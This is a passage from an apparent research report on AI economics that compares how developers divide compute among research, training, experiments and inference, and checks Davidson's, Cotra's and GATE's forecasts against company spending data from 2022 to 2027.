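The five-year delay is only an example, but delay could matter far more in a fast takeoff. If a planner expects growth of 20% a year, GATE's formula gives a required return of 34%, and a dollar saved five years from now is worth only 23 cents today. Research that takes five years cannot help a developer with a training run planned for next year.

If physical limits halved r for hardware, the best share for hardware research in the simple case would drop from 70% to 54%. Davidson did not investigate how close current chips are to those limits, so the halving in the table is also only an illustration.

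The remaining sixfold gap could come from competition, because a better chip helps everyone who can buy it. If two rivals both get chips twice as good, neither gains on the other. A developer that cares only about its lead would spend nothing on hardware research and split its money between software research (56%) and chips (44%). Chipmakers have a stronger reason to pay for hardware research, but only to the extent that they can charge more for better chips. The estimate of r could also be wrong. With GATE's figure of 1.8, the same adjustments give $0.28, only about twice what the industry spends.

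Software improvements spread to rivals too, though more slowly. Epoch AI points out that even a company that instantly understood a competitor's new method would need to train a new model, which might take three months. It doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth as much computing power.

Better software also improves chips already in use, an advantage that *GATE* represents. Suppose a company replaces the 30% of its capacity that wears out each year and otherwise doesn't expand. Doubling its software efficiency doubles its effective compute at once, while doubling FLOP/$ raises it by 30% after a year and 66% after three. The advantage is much smaller during a boom, because most capacity is then new. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate chips less than a year old make up almost 80% of the total.

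### Training a model or running it

The equal-return rule also applies to how a company divides the chips it already has. It can use them for a larger training run, which makes each copy of a model more capable, or for inference, which lets it run more copies.

Two estimates from Cunningham and colleagues roughly indicate how best to split computation between training AI models and running copies of them. The first is how much capability improves with training computation, and the second is how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies. Together they imply that a 10% larger training run adds as much AI labour as running 10–20% more copies, so training should get between half and two thirds of the computation spent on the two. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the second estimate is out of date and combines studies of different tasks and models.

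The best split also changes over time. In GATE, training is valuable mainly because it lets AI do more tasks. Once AI can do every task that people do, more training adds nothing, so the planner stops training and uses all its chips to run digital workers. This happens because GATE includes only tasks that people can do. A real company would probably keep training, since AI that could do things no human can would also be worth money. GATE's forecast that training falls to zero is therefore a poor guide to spending after full automation.

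In the Full Takeoff Model, capital, labour and computation go to three activities: producing goods and services, hardware research and software research (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*). The share of the world's computation used for AI research rises over time to a cap of about 20%. This share doesn't depend on what the research earns, so a rise in research productivity doesn't shift chips from customers to researchers.

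### Experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, but GATE does not model this use. Published figures support Greenblatt's view, in his review for Epoch AI, that these experiments use more computation than training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computation for research and development with the cost of training the models they released. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

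| Company | Period | Spending on computation for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated how many operations each released model took to train and converted them into dollars, assuming an hour on one chip cost between $1.50 and $3.00. The result for MiniMax is especially uncertain because its video generator, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the estimated training cost and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

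These are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because a company keeps its chips busy during a final run, whereas they often sit idle between experiments or while someone fixes a failed one.

In the simple case, an r of 1.25 justifies only $1.25 of software research for each dollar of training. OpenAI spent more than $9 on other research computation for each dollar of final training, even before paying its researchers. The formula for research that keeps paying off can explain most of this. With r at 1.25 and a required return of 20%, the best division depends on how fast budgets grow:

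| Growth of budgets | Research per dollar of final training | Final training as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Triple every year | $6.90 | 13% |
| Double every year | $4.30 | 19% |
| Grow at 20% a year | $1.25 | 44% |

When budgets triple every year, companies should experiment heavily, because each discovery will soon improve much larger training runs. If budget growth slowed to 20% a year, they should move chips from experiments to final training runs. Raising the final runs' share of chips from 13% to 44% would make those runs more than three times larger without extra spending. The largest training runs could therefore keep growing for a year or so after investment slowed. A forecast that ties their size to total spending would miss this growth.

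The formula counts only a company's own research, but a company behind the leaders can also copy what works. It should therefore need fewer experiments and put more of its computation into final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since it spends a similar share of its computation on final runs to OpenAI. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

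Fewer figures include the cost of serving customers. In its breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion, or 42%, went to training models. The total comes from a projected loss that leaves out some costs, such as depreciation. Using the larger operating loss that Peck reports raises expenses to nearly $14 billion and lowers training's share to about 30%. The rest includes salaries as well as computation for customers, so neither percentage shows how Anthropic divides its chips.

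### When AI does the research

Companies can also use their chips to run AI systems that write code and carry out experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less. By the equal-return rule, such a large shift means OpenAI believes AI's contribution to research has become much more valuable.

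Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, using internal test results, staffing data, surveys and about 15 interviews (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training computation does not explain the speedup, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. If that is right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old pace, so AI makes progress about two thirds faster.

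The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, as one would expect if its research gains would be worth less once rivals could copy them.

If each dollar of research achieves two thirds more, the return on the next dollar of research also rises by two thirds. The company should then move chips from training and customers into research until the returns on all three are equal again. In the formula, the best accumulated total of research becomes two thirds larger, but once the company reaches that total, the best share for research falls back to its old level. A lasting change in the share requires a higher r or faster growth. A company that expects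 AI to keep getting better at research has some reason to wait, because the same work will cost less next year, but waiting is risky if its rivals don't wait.

The gain could become much larger if AI could do all of the research. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson imagines a developer that trains such an AI over four months, then runs about 100 million AI researchers on a tenth of the same chips. He estimates that doubling software efficiency would by then take about four million years of human research, which the AI researchers could complete in about two weeks. At that speed, chips would be worth far more in research than in serving customers, and the Full Takeoff Model's 20% cap would keep research well below the best level.

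That calculation assumes that AI researchers have enough chips for their experiments. Forethought, a research organisation, simulates software progress using research labour and computation for experiments, and holds the computation constant while AI labour grows. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether a fixed supply of computation would be enough. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that AI labour alone could not produce an explosive acceleration. In that case, a company with millions of AI researchers should spend its next dollar on chips for their experiments. If small experiments can predict what works in large models, it should run more AI researchers instead.

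Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of companies' research budgets goes to running AI. Companies could help by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

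## What has been spent since 2022, compared with the models

When Davidson wrote his report, AI chips brought in about $20 billion a year, and he expected world spending on them to grow fivefold by 2030. Company spending since then is a first test of his growth rates, Cotra's projection for training runs and GATE's optimum.

### Spending from 2022 to 2027

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
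|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of five American cloud companies ($ billion) | 162 | – | – | 448 | 770 | over 1,000 |
| Capital expenditure of eight or nine cloud companies worldwide ($ billion) | – | 159 | 261 | 465 | 957 | over 1,500 |
| Sales of AI chips ($ billion) | 10 | 32 | 100 | – | – | – |
| AI computing power sold by the end of the year (million H100s) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 7 | 20 | – | – |

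The first row covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The totals for 2022 and 2025 come from Voronoi, a site for data graphics. The later figures extend the trend in Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which finds growth of 70% a year since early 2023. Wachter and Wachter's lower total for 2025, $381 billion, probably leaves out equipment acquired through leases.

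The research firm TrendForce follows a wider group that includes Chinese companies. 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast of 14 October 2026 that nine companies will spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, up another 60%. The figures for 2023 and 2024 leave out ByteDance. They are derived from TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), which put the other eight companies' 2025 spending at $420 billion, 61% more than in 2024 and about as much as in 2023 and 2024 combined.

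The chip sales row adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, which mostly cover Nvidia in the first two years. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by one assumed price for each chip model, so this row cannot show the same chip getting more expensive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the total tripled during 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents. The last row starts from that estimate, and its figures for 2022 and 2023 are calculated backwards from there using Epoch AI's average growth of 3.3-fold a year. Companies need a few months to install new chips, so only about 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

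Sales have grown much further since 2024. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, of which about 93%, or $108 billion, came from data centres. That is more than five times what Davidson thought the whole AI chip market earned in a year. At that pace, Nvidia's data-centre sales would be about $430 billion a year, more than four times the $100 billion that fivefold growth would give the whole market in 2030. Nvidia's data-centre figure includes networking equipment as well as chips.

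Training runs have become more expensive too, though the evidence is thinner. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to show that the most expensive known run by July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, and puts the current cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a continuously compounded growth rate of about 69% a year. Epoch AI reports a trend of 3.5-fold growth a year, which would have multiplied the cost by about 65 over the same period. Either growth has slowed or developers no longer disclose their largest runs. The second explanation is at least partly right, since Epoch AI has little data on the leading closed models after early 2025.

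Developers' total spending on computing has grown faster than the cost of known training runs. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Research on chips is the hardest item to measure. The semiconductor industry spent about $70 billion on it when Davidson wrote, or roughly an eighth of its revenue. Gartner (2026) expects revenue of $1.6 trillion in 2026. The same share of that would be about $200 billion, which implies growth of 27% a year. But more than half of that revenue comes from memory chips, whose prices have soared, and companies rarely hire engineers as fast as prices rise. Revenue alone is not enough to tell whether spending is closer to the $82 billion implied by Davidson's growth rate before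 wake-up (4% a year) or the $138 billion implied by his rate afterwards (17%).

### Separating prices from quantities

Growth of 106% a year is equivalent to an instantaneous rate of 72%. That rate is for dollars, while Davidson's 22% is for the number of chips. The next table converts the main figures to instantaneous rates.

| | Growth over a year | Instantaneous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nine companies' capital expenditure, 2026 | 106% | 72% |
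| Nine companies' capital expenditure, 2027 | 60% | 47% |
| AI server revenue, 2027 | 92% | 65% |
| AI servers shipped, 2026 | 32% | 28% |
| AI servers shipped, 2027 | 36% | 31% |
| Memory supplied for servers and AI chips, 2027 | 27% | 24% |
| Davidson's number of chips after wake-up | 25% | 22% |

All the forecasts in the table are TrendForce's. It expects AI server revenue to rise from $479 billion to almost $920 billion in 2027 while shipments rise by 36%, so the average server would cost 41% more. Part of that increase pays for more powerful chips, and part pays for the same components at higher prices. *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion* (Lee, 2026) reports a lower forecast from a Taiwanese institute, which expects shipments to grow by only 17.8% in 2027.

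TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in capital expenditure in 2027 from 50% to 60% because shortages had pushed up the price of parts, some suppliers wanted payment in advance, and it expected servers to cost more. The extra ten percentage points amount to about $96 billion, which could be spent without buying any more servers. Advance payments also move spending from later years into 2027, which will make growth in 2028 look weaker than it is.

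Memory explains much of the price increase. In TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), the contract price of server memory rises by 64% in the second half of 2025 and by about another 270% in 2026. Memory's share of the cloud companies' capital expenditure rises from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If total spending rose by 50%, as TrendForce then expected, spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9%.

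The 68% is probably too high. It would mean that the cloud companies spend about $940 billion on memory in 2027, when Gartner expects worldwide memory sales of more than $1 trillion. That would leave very little for phones, personal computers and everyone else's servers. But even a much smaller share would mean that higher prices account for a large part of the growth in budgets.

Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in a year mainly because it sold more servers, rather than because it charged more for each, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Computing power has grown much faster than the number of servers. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of newly sold AI chips has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 92% a year when compounded continuously. Performance per dollar improved by 40% a year on the same basis, which implies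 that spending grew by about 52% a year. That is close to the 53% growth in the cloud companies' capital expenditure.

### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | What it assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | The cost of the largest run grows by 28% a year | About 69% a year since GPT-4 |
| Full Takeoff Model, before wake-up | World spending on AI chips grows fivefold from 2022 to 2030 | Fivefold by 2024 |
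| Full Takeoff Model, before wake-up | The cost of the largest run grows by 75% a year | About 69% a year since GPT-4 |
| Full Takeoff Model, after wake-up | The number of chips grows by 22% a year | AI server shipments grow by 28–31% in 2026–27 |
| GATE | The best level of AI investment in 2025 is $25 trillion | Nine companies invested $465 billion |

Cotra underestimated how fast the cost of training runs would grow, but the costs she projected were not too low. Her projection of $4 billion in 2030, with growth of 28% a year, implies about $1.3 billion in 2026, more than any known run has cost. If the largest run cost $400 million in mid-2026 and that figure kept growing at 69% a year, it would pass her projection in about 2029. Developers may already have spent more than she projected without disclosing it. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, the largest Epoch AI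 has found, cost $35 billion. Spread over five years, that comes to almost $2 billion for 100 days' use of the whole site, before electricity.

Davidson predicted the cost of training runs well but the AI chip market badly. Annual sales of AI chips reached about $100 billion in 2024, so the fivefold increase he expected over eight years took two. The number of AI chips Nvidia sold also grew about fivefold, from 0.8 million in 2022 to 3.8 million in 2024. That is 80% a year, far above the 22% he predicted. Chip factories had switched from other products to AI chips, which he knew could happen but did not include in his rate. The 22% is much closer to current growth in servers and memory, now that AI takes up so much of the industry's capacity.

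Computing power has still grown about twice as fast as in his model. Just after wake-up, the model has 22% more chips and 23% better hardware each year, which together increase computing power by 45% a year. Epoch AI measured 92% a year for new chips. Hardware has improved faster than he expected and has also sold in larger numbers.

Davidson also expected the largest training run to take a growing share of the world's chips. His figures for 2022 imply a share of about 0.01%. Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knows of, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, or roughly 0.1% of what the world's AI chips could do in a year. Davidson's schedule gives a fivefold rise over three years, while the actual rise appears to have been at least tenfold, but his estimate of world capacity could be wrong by a factor of ten. On these figures, the largest known run could still suddenly grow about a hundredfold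 before reaching his limit of 10%, which is about half the jump his schedule would have left room for.

GATE's optimum for 2025 was $25 trillion, 54 times what the nine companies invested that year. Potlogea and Ho compared it with Stargate's planned $500 billion, which they called "puny". The nine companies now spend almost twice that in a year, and if their investment kept growing by 60% a year after 2026, it would reach $25 trillion in about 2033. GATE calculates the best investment for a planner rather than forecasting what companies will do, so this gap does not refute it the way chip sales refute Davidson's fivefold estimate.

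Purchases since 2024, however, contradict two of GATE's inputs. GATE starts with computing capacity equal to about 330,000 H100s, but the world had about 7 million by the end of 2024. Its cost formula makes chips 39 times as expensive as normal when purchases in one year equal twice the existing stock. That happened in 2025, and chips still gave more performance per dollar than before, so supply was far more flexible than the formula allows. Correcting the formula could raise or lower optimal spending, since the planner could buy the same chips for less but would also have a reason to buy more.

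### Spending before the 6% trigger

In Davidson's model, investment speeds up once AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks, around 2034 in its best-guess forecast. Actual investment sped up in 2023, when AI was far below that threshold by the model's own measure. In the model, automating even 5% of tasks takes about 10^30.6 FLOP of effective compute, more than 100,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Grok 4 still falls short by a factor of about 300, even assuming algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2022.

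Those training requirements are guesses, and AI may be able to do 6% of tasks with far less computation. It may well have passed 6% by late 2026. But in 2023 AI companies earned billions of dollars, while 6% of cognitive work was worth about $3 trillion a year. GPT-4 could not have done that much work even if employers had spent a year adapting to it.

Companies therefore bought chips before AI could do the work that was supposed to justify them, which suggests that they were investing for returns they expected later. GATE's planner also moves money into computing long before AI produces much. Davidson thought that an impressive demonstration could persuade investors, and the early spending fits that explanation better than it fits his threshold. Companies could also have spent early because they feared losing customers to rivals.

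### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Nvidia's AI chip sales had been flat that year, at $2.5–2.7 billion a quarter by Epoch AI's estimates. They stayed at $2.7 billion in the first quarter of 2023, then doubled in the second and doubled again by the fourth.

| Nvidia's AI chips | Fourth quarter of 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sold | 174,000 | 466,000 | 2.7-fold |
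| Estimated value | $2.5 billion | $11.4 billion | 4.6-fold |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 77,000 | 450,000 | 5.8-fold |

The timing fits a response to ChatGPT, with a delay of about half a year while customers placed orders and Nvidia filled them. But Nvidia had also just introduced the H100, which was about three times as powerful as the chip it replaced, and some customers would have upgraded anyway. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and its effect is impossible to separate from ChatGPT's.

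Total budgets were slower to rise than chip orders. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* reports that the largest data-centre operators' quarterly capital expenditure grew by almost 180% in the three years after ChatGPT's release, to $142 billion. If growth in the last of those years was 72%, the same as the rate for the previous quarter, spending rose by only about 28% a year in the first two. Companies seem to have first moved money from ordinary servers to AI chips, then increased their budgets. A model that tracks only total investment would have dated the change at least a year too late.

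### After DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones and reportedly cost much less to train. Many investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia's share price fell sharply.

Hyperscale capital expenditure was $127 billion in the second quarter of 2025, 72% more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025). Growth over the previous four quarters was also 72%, so there is no visible change in pace. In March 2025, analysts told Fierce Network that they did not expect the shift from training models towards running them to change their data centre forecasts.

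Spending in those months is weak evidence about DeepSeek's effect, because companies had ordered most of the chips and buildings in 2024. The plans they made afterwards are better evidence, and those led to even faster growth in 2026, but nobody knows what they would have spent without DeepSeek. Cheaper training gives a profit-maximising company a reason to buy more computation, because each dollar achieves more. It also gives the company a reason to buy less, because rivals can catch up for less money, which reduces the profit from being ahead. If these effects roughly cancel out, a company that responds to incentives will spend about as much as one that follows a fixed schedule.

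### After strong and weak results

Anthropic's and OpenAI's budgets are the clearest case of investment that responds to returns. Anthropic's spending followed its revenue closely. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its quarterly computing bill rose from about $3 billion in that quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI probably caused the roughly 30% rise in AI chip rental prices in early 2026.

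Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Amazon was nevertheless on course to increase capital expenditure by more than half that year, to over $230 billion. Its operating cash flow had risen by 30%, so free cash flow fell because of the investment itself, not because the business was weak. No large cloud company has had a really bad year since the boom began, so nobody can yet tell how far one would cut its capital expenditure in response.

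Other companies raised their spending plans in the spring of 2026. TrendForce (2026) reports that Meta's rose from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion and Google's from $175–185 billion to $180–190 billion. Microsoft's plan for $190 billion included about $25 billion to cover higher component prices. Microsoft seems to have decided how much computing power it wanted and accepted the higher cost, since with a fixed dollar budget it would have bought fewer components.

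Analysts have had to revise their forecasts again and again, always upwards. TrendForce's expected growth for 2026 rose as follows:

| Date of forecast | Expected growth in capital expenditure in 2026 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 24% |
| Early 2026 | 61% |
| May 2026 | 79% |
| August 2026 | 98% |
| October 2026 | 106% |

In 2025, Dell'Oro, another research firm, expected the world's annual spending on data centres to reach $1 trillion by 2029. Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the firm now expects spending to reach that level in 2026.

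A simple trend line did better. In February 2026 Epoch AI extended the growth of the previous three years and projected that the five American companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they spent $156.1 billion. Over a few quarters, a path fixed in advance can beat forecasters who study company plans. But the trend starts in 2023, after spending had sped up, and the same method applied in 2022 would have missed the boom.

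### When growth has to slow

The five companies' operating cash flow is growing by 23% a year, while their capital expenditure is growing by 70%. Epoch AI calculates that if both trends continue, capital expenditure will overtake operating cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. Oracle has already passed that point. Alphabet would reach it in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028. Even so, an August 2026 Epoch AI study of Anthropic concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first constraint on the leading developers.

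Physical limits may come sooner. Suppliers expect to deliver only 27% more memory for servers and AI chips in 2027, so buyers who want computing capacity to grow faster will have to design systems that use less memory. DIGITIMES's *AI供應鏈2027仍有好光景 電力與監管壓力2028顯現* (2026) reports that server suppliers are still confident about 2027, with cloud companies' capital expenditure at about $1.17 trillion, but predicts that power shortages and tighter American rules on renting computing power abroad will be felt in 2028.

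Epoch AI also sees the size of the economy as a limit on AI investment, which is approaching 1% of world output and 3% of American GDP. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power every year, while the world's total only triples. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the AI computing power in use at the end of 2025. If their combined computing power keeps quadrupling while the total triples, a 20% share will grow to 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year from a base of around $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

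Some forecasts already include a sharp slowdown. In June 2026 Goldman Sachs expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to invest $5.3 trillion by 2030 (investingLive, 2026). The four companies planned to spend about $740 billion in 2026. If the total covers the five years from 2026, their spending would grow by only about 18% a year. Analysts have often underestimated this boom, so the $5.3 trillion forecast may rise too.

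### What slower spending would do to AI timelines

Computing power would keep growing even if spending stayed flat, because chips improve every year and purchases in 2026 far exceed the number of old chips that need replacing. The table starts with 47 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2026, including 33 million bought that year. It assumes that performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, 30% of capacity wears out each year (as in GATE), and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The last column gives the time until effective compute reaches 1,000 times its level at the end of 2026.

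| Spending on chips after 2026 | Growth in computing power by the end of 2030 | Years to 1,000 times the effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 70% a year | 40-fold | 3.4 |
| Grows by 18% a year | 11-fold | 4.1 |
| Stops growing | 6-fold | 4.4 |
| Halves in 2027, then stops growing | 3-fold | 4.9 |

Halving investment delays the thousandfold increase by about a year and a half, which is surprisingly little for a severe crash. The delay is short mainly because algorithms supply much of the progress in every row, and the calculation assumes they improve at the same rate however much companies spend. But researchers need chips for their experiments, and some would lose their jobs in a crash. If algorithms improved only half as fast after spending stopped growing, the increase would take 7 years instead of 4.4. How long a slowdown would delay advanced AI therefore depends more on what happens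 to research than on the number of chips.

The table assumes that the largest training runs keep the same share of the world's computing power, but a developer with enough money could raise that share, especially if rivals were cutting back and renting out their chips cheaply. Tripling the share would bring almost as much gain as a year of progress in algorithms. However, fewer developers could afford such runs, and a company that had just lost its investors' confidence could not.
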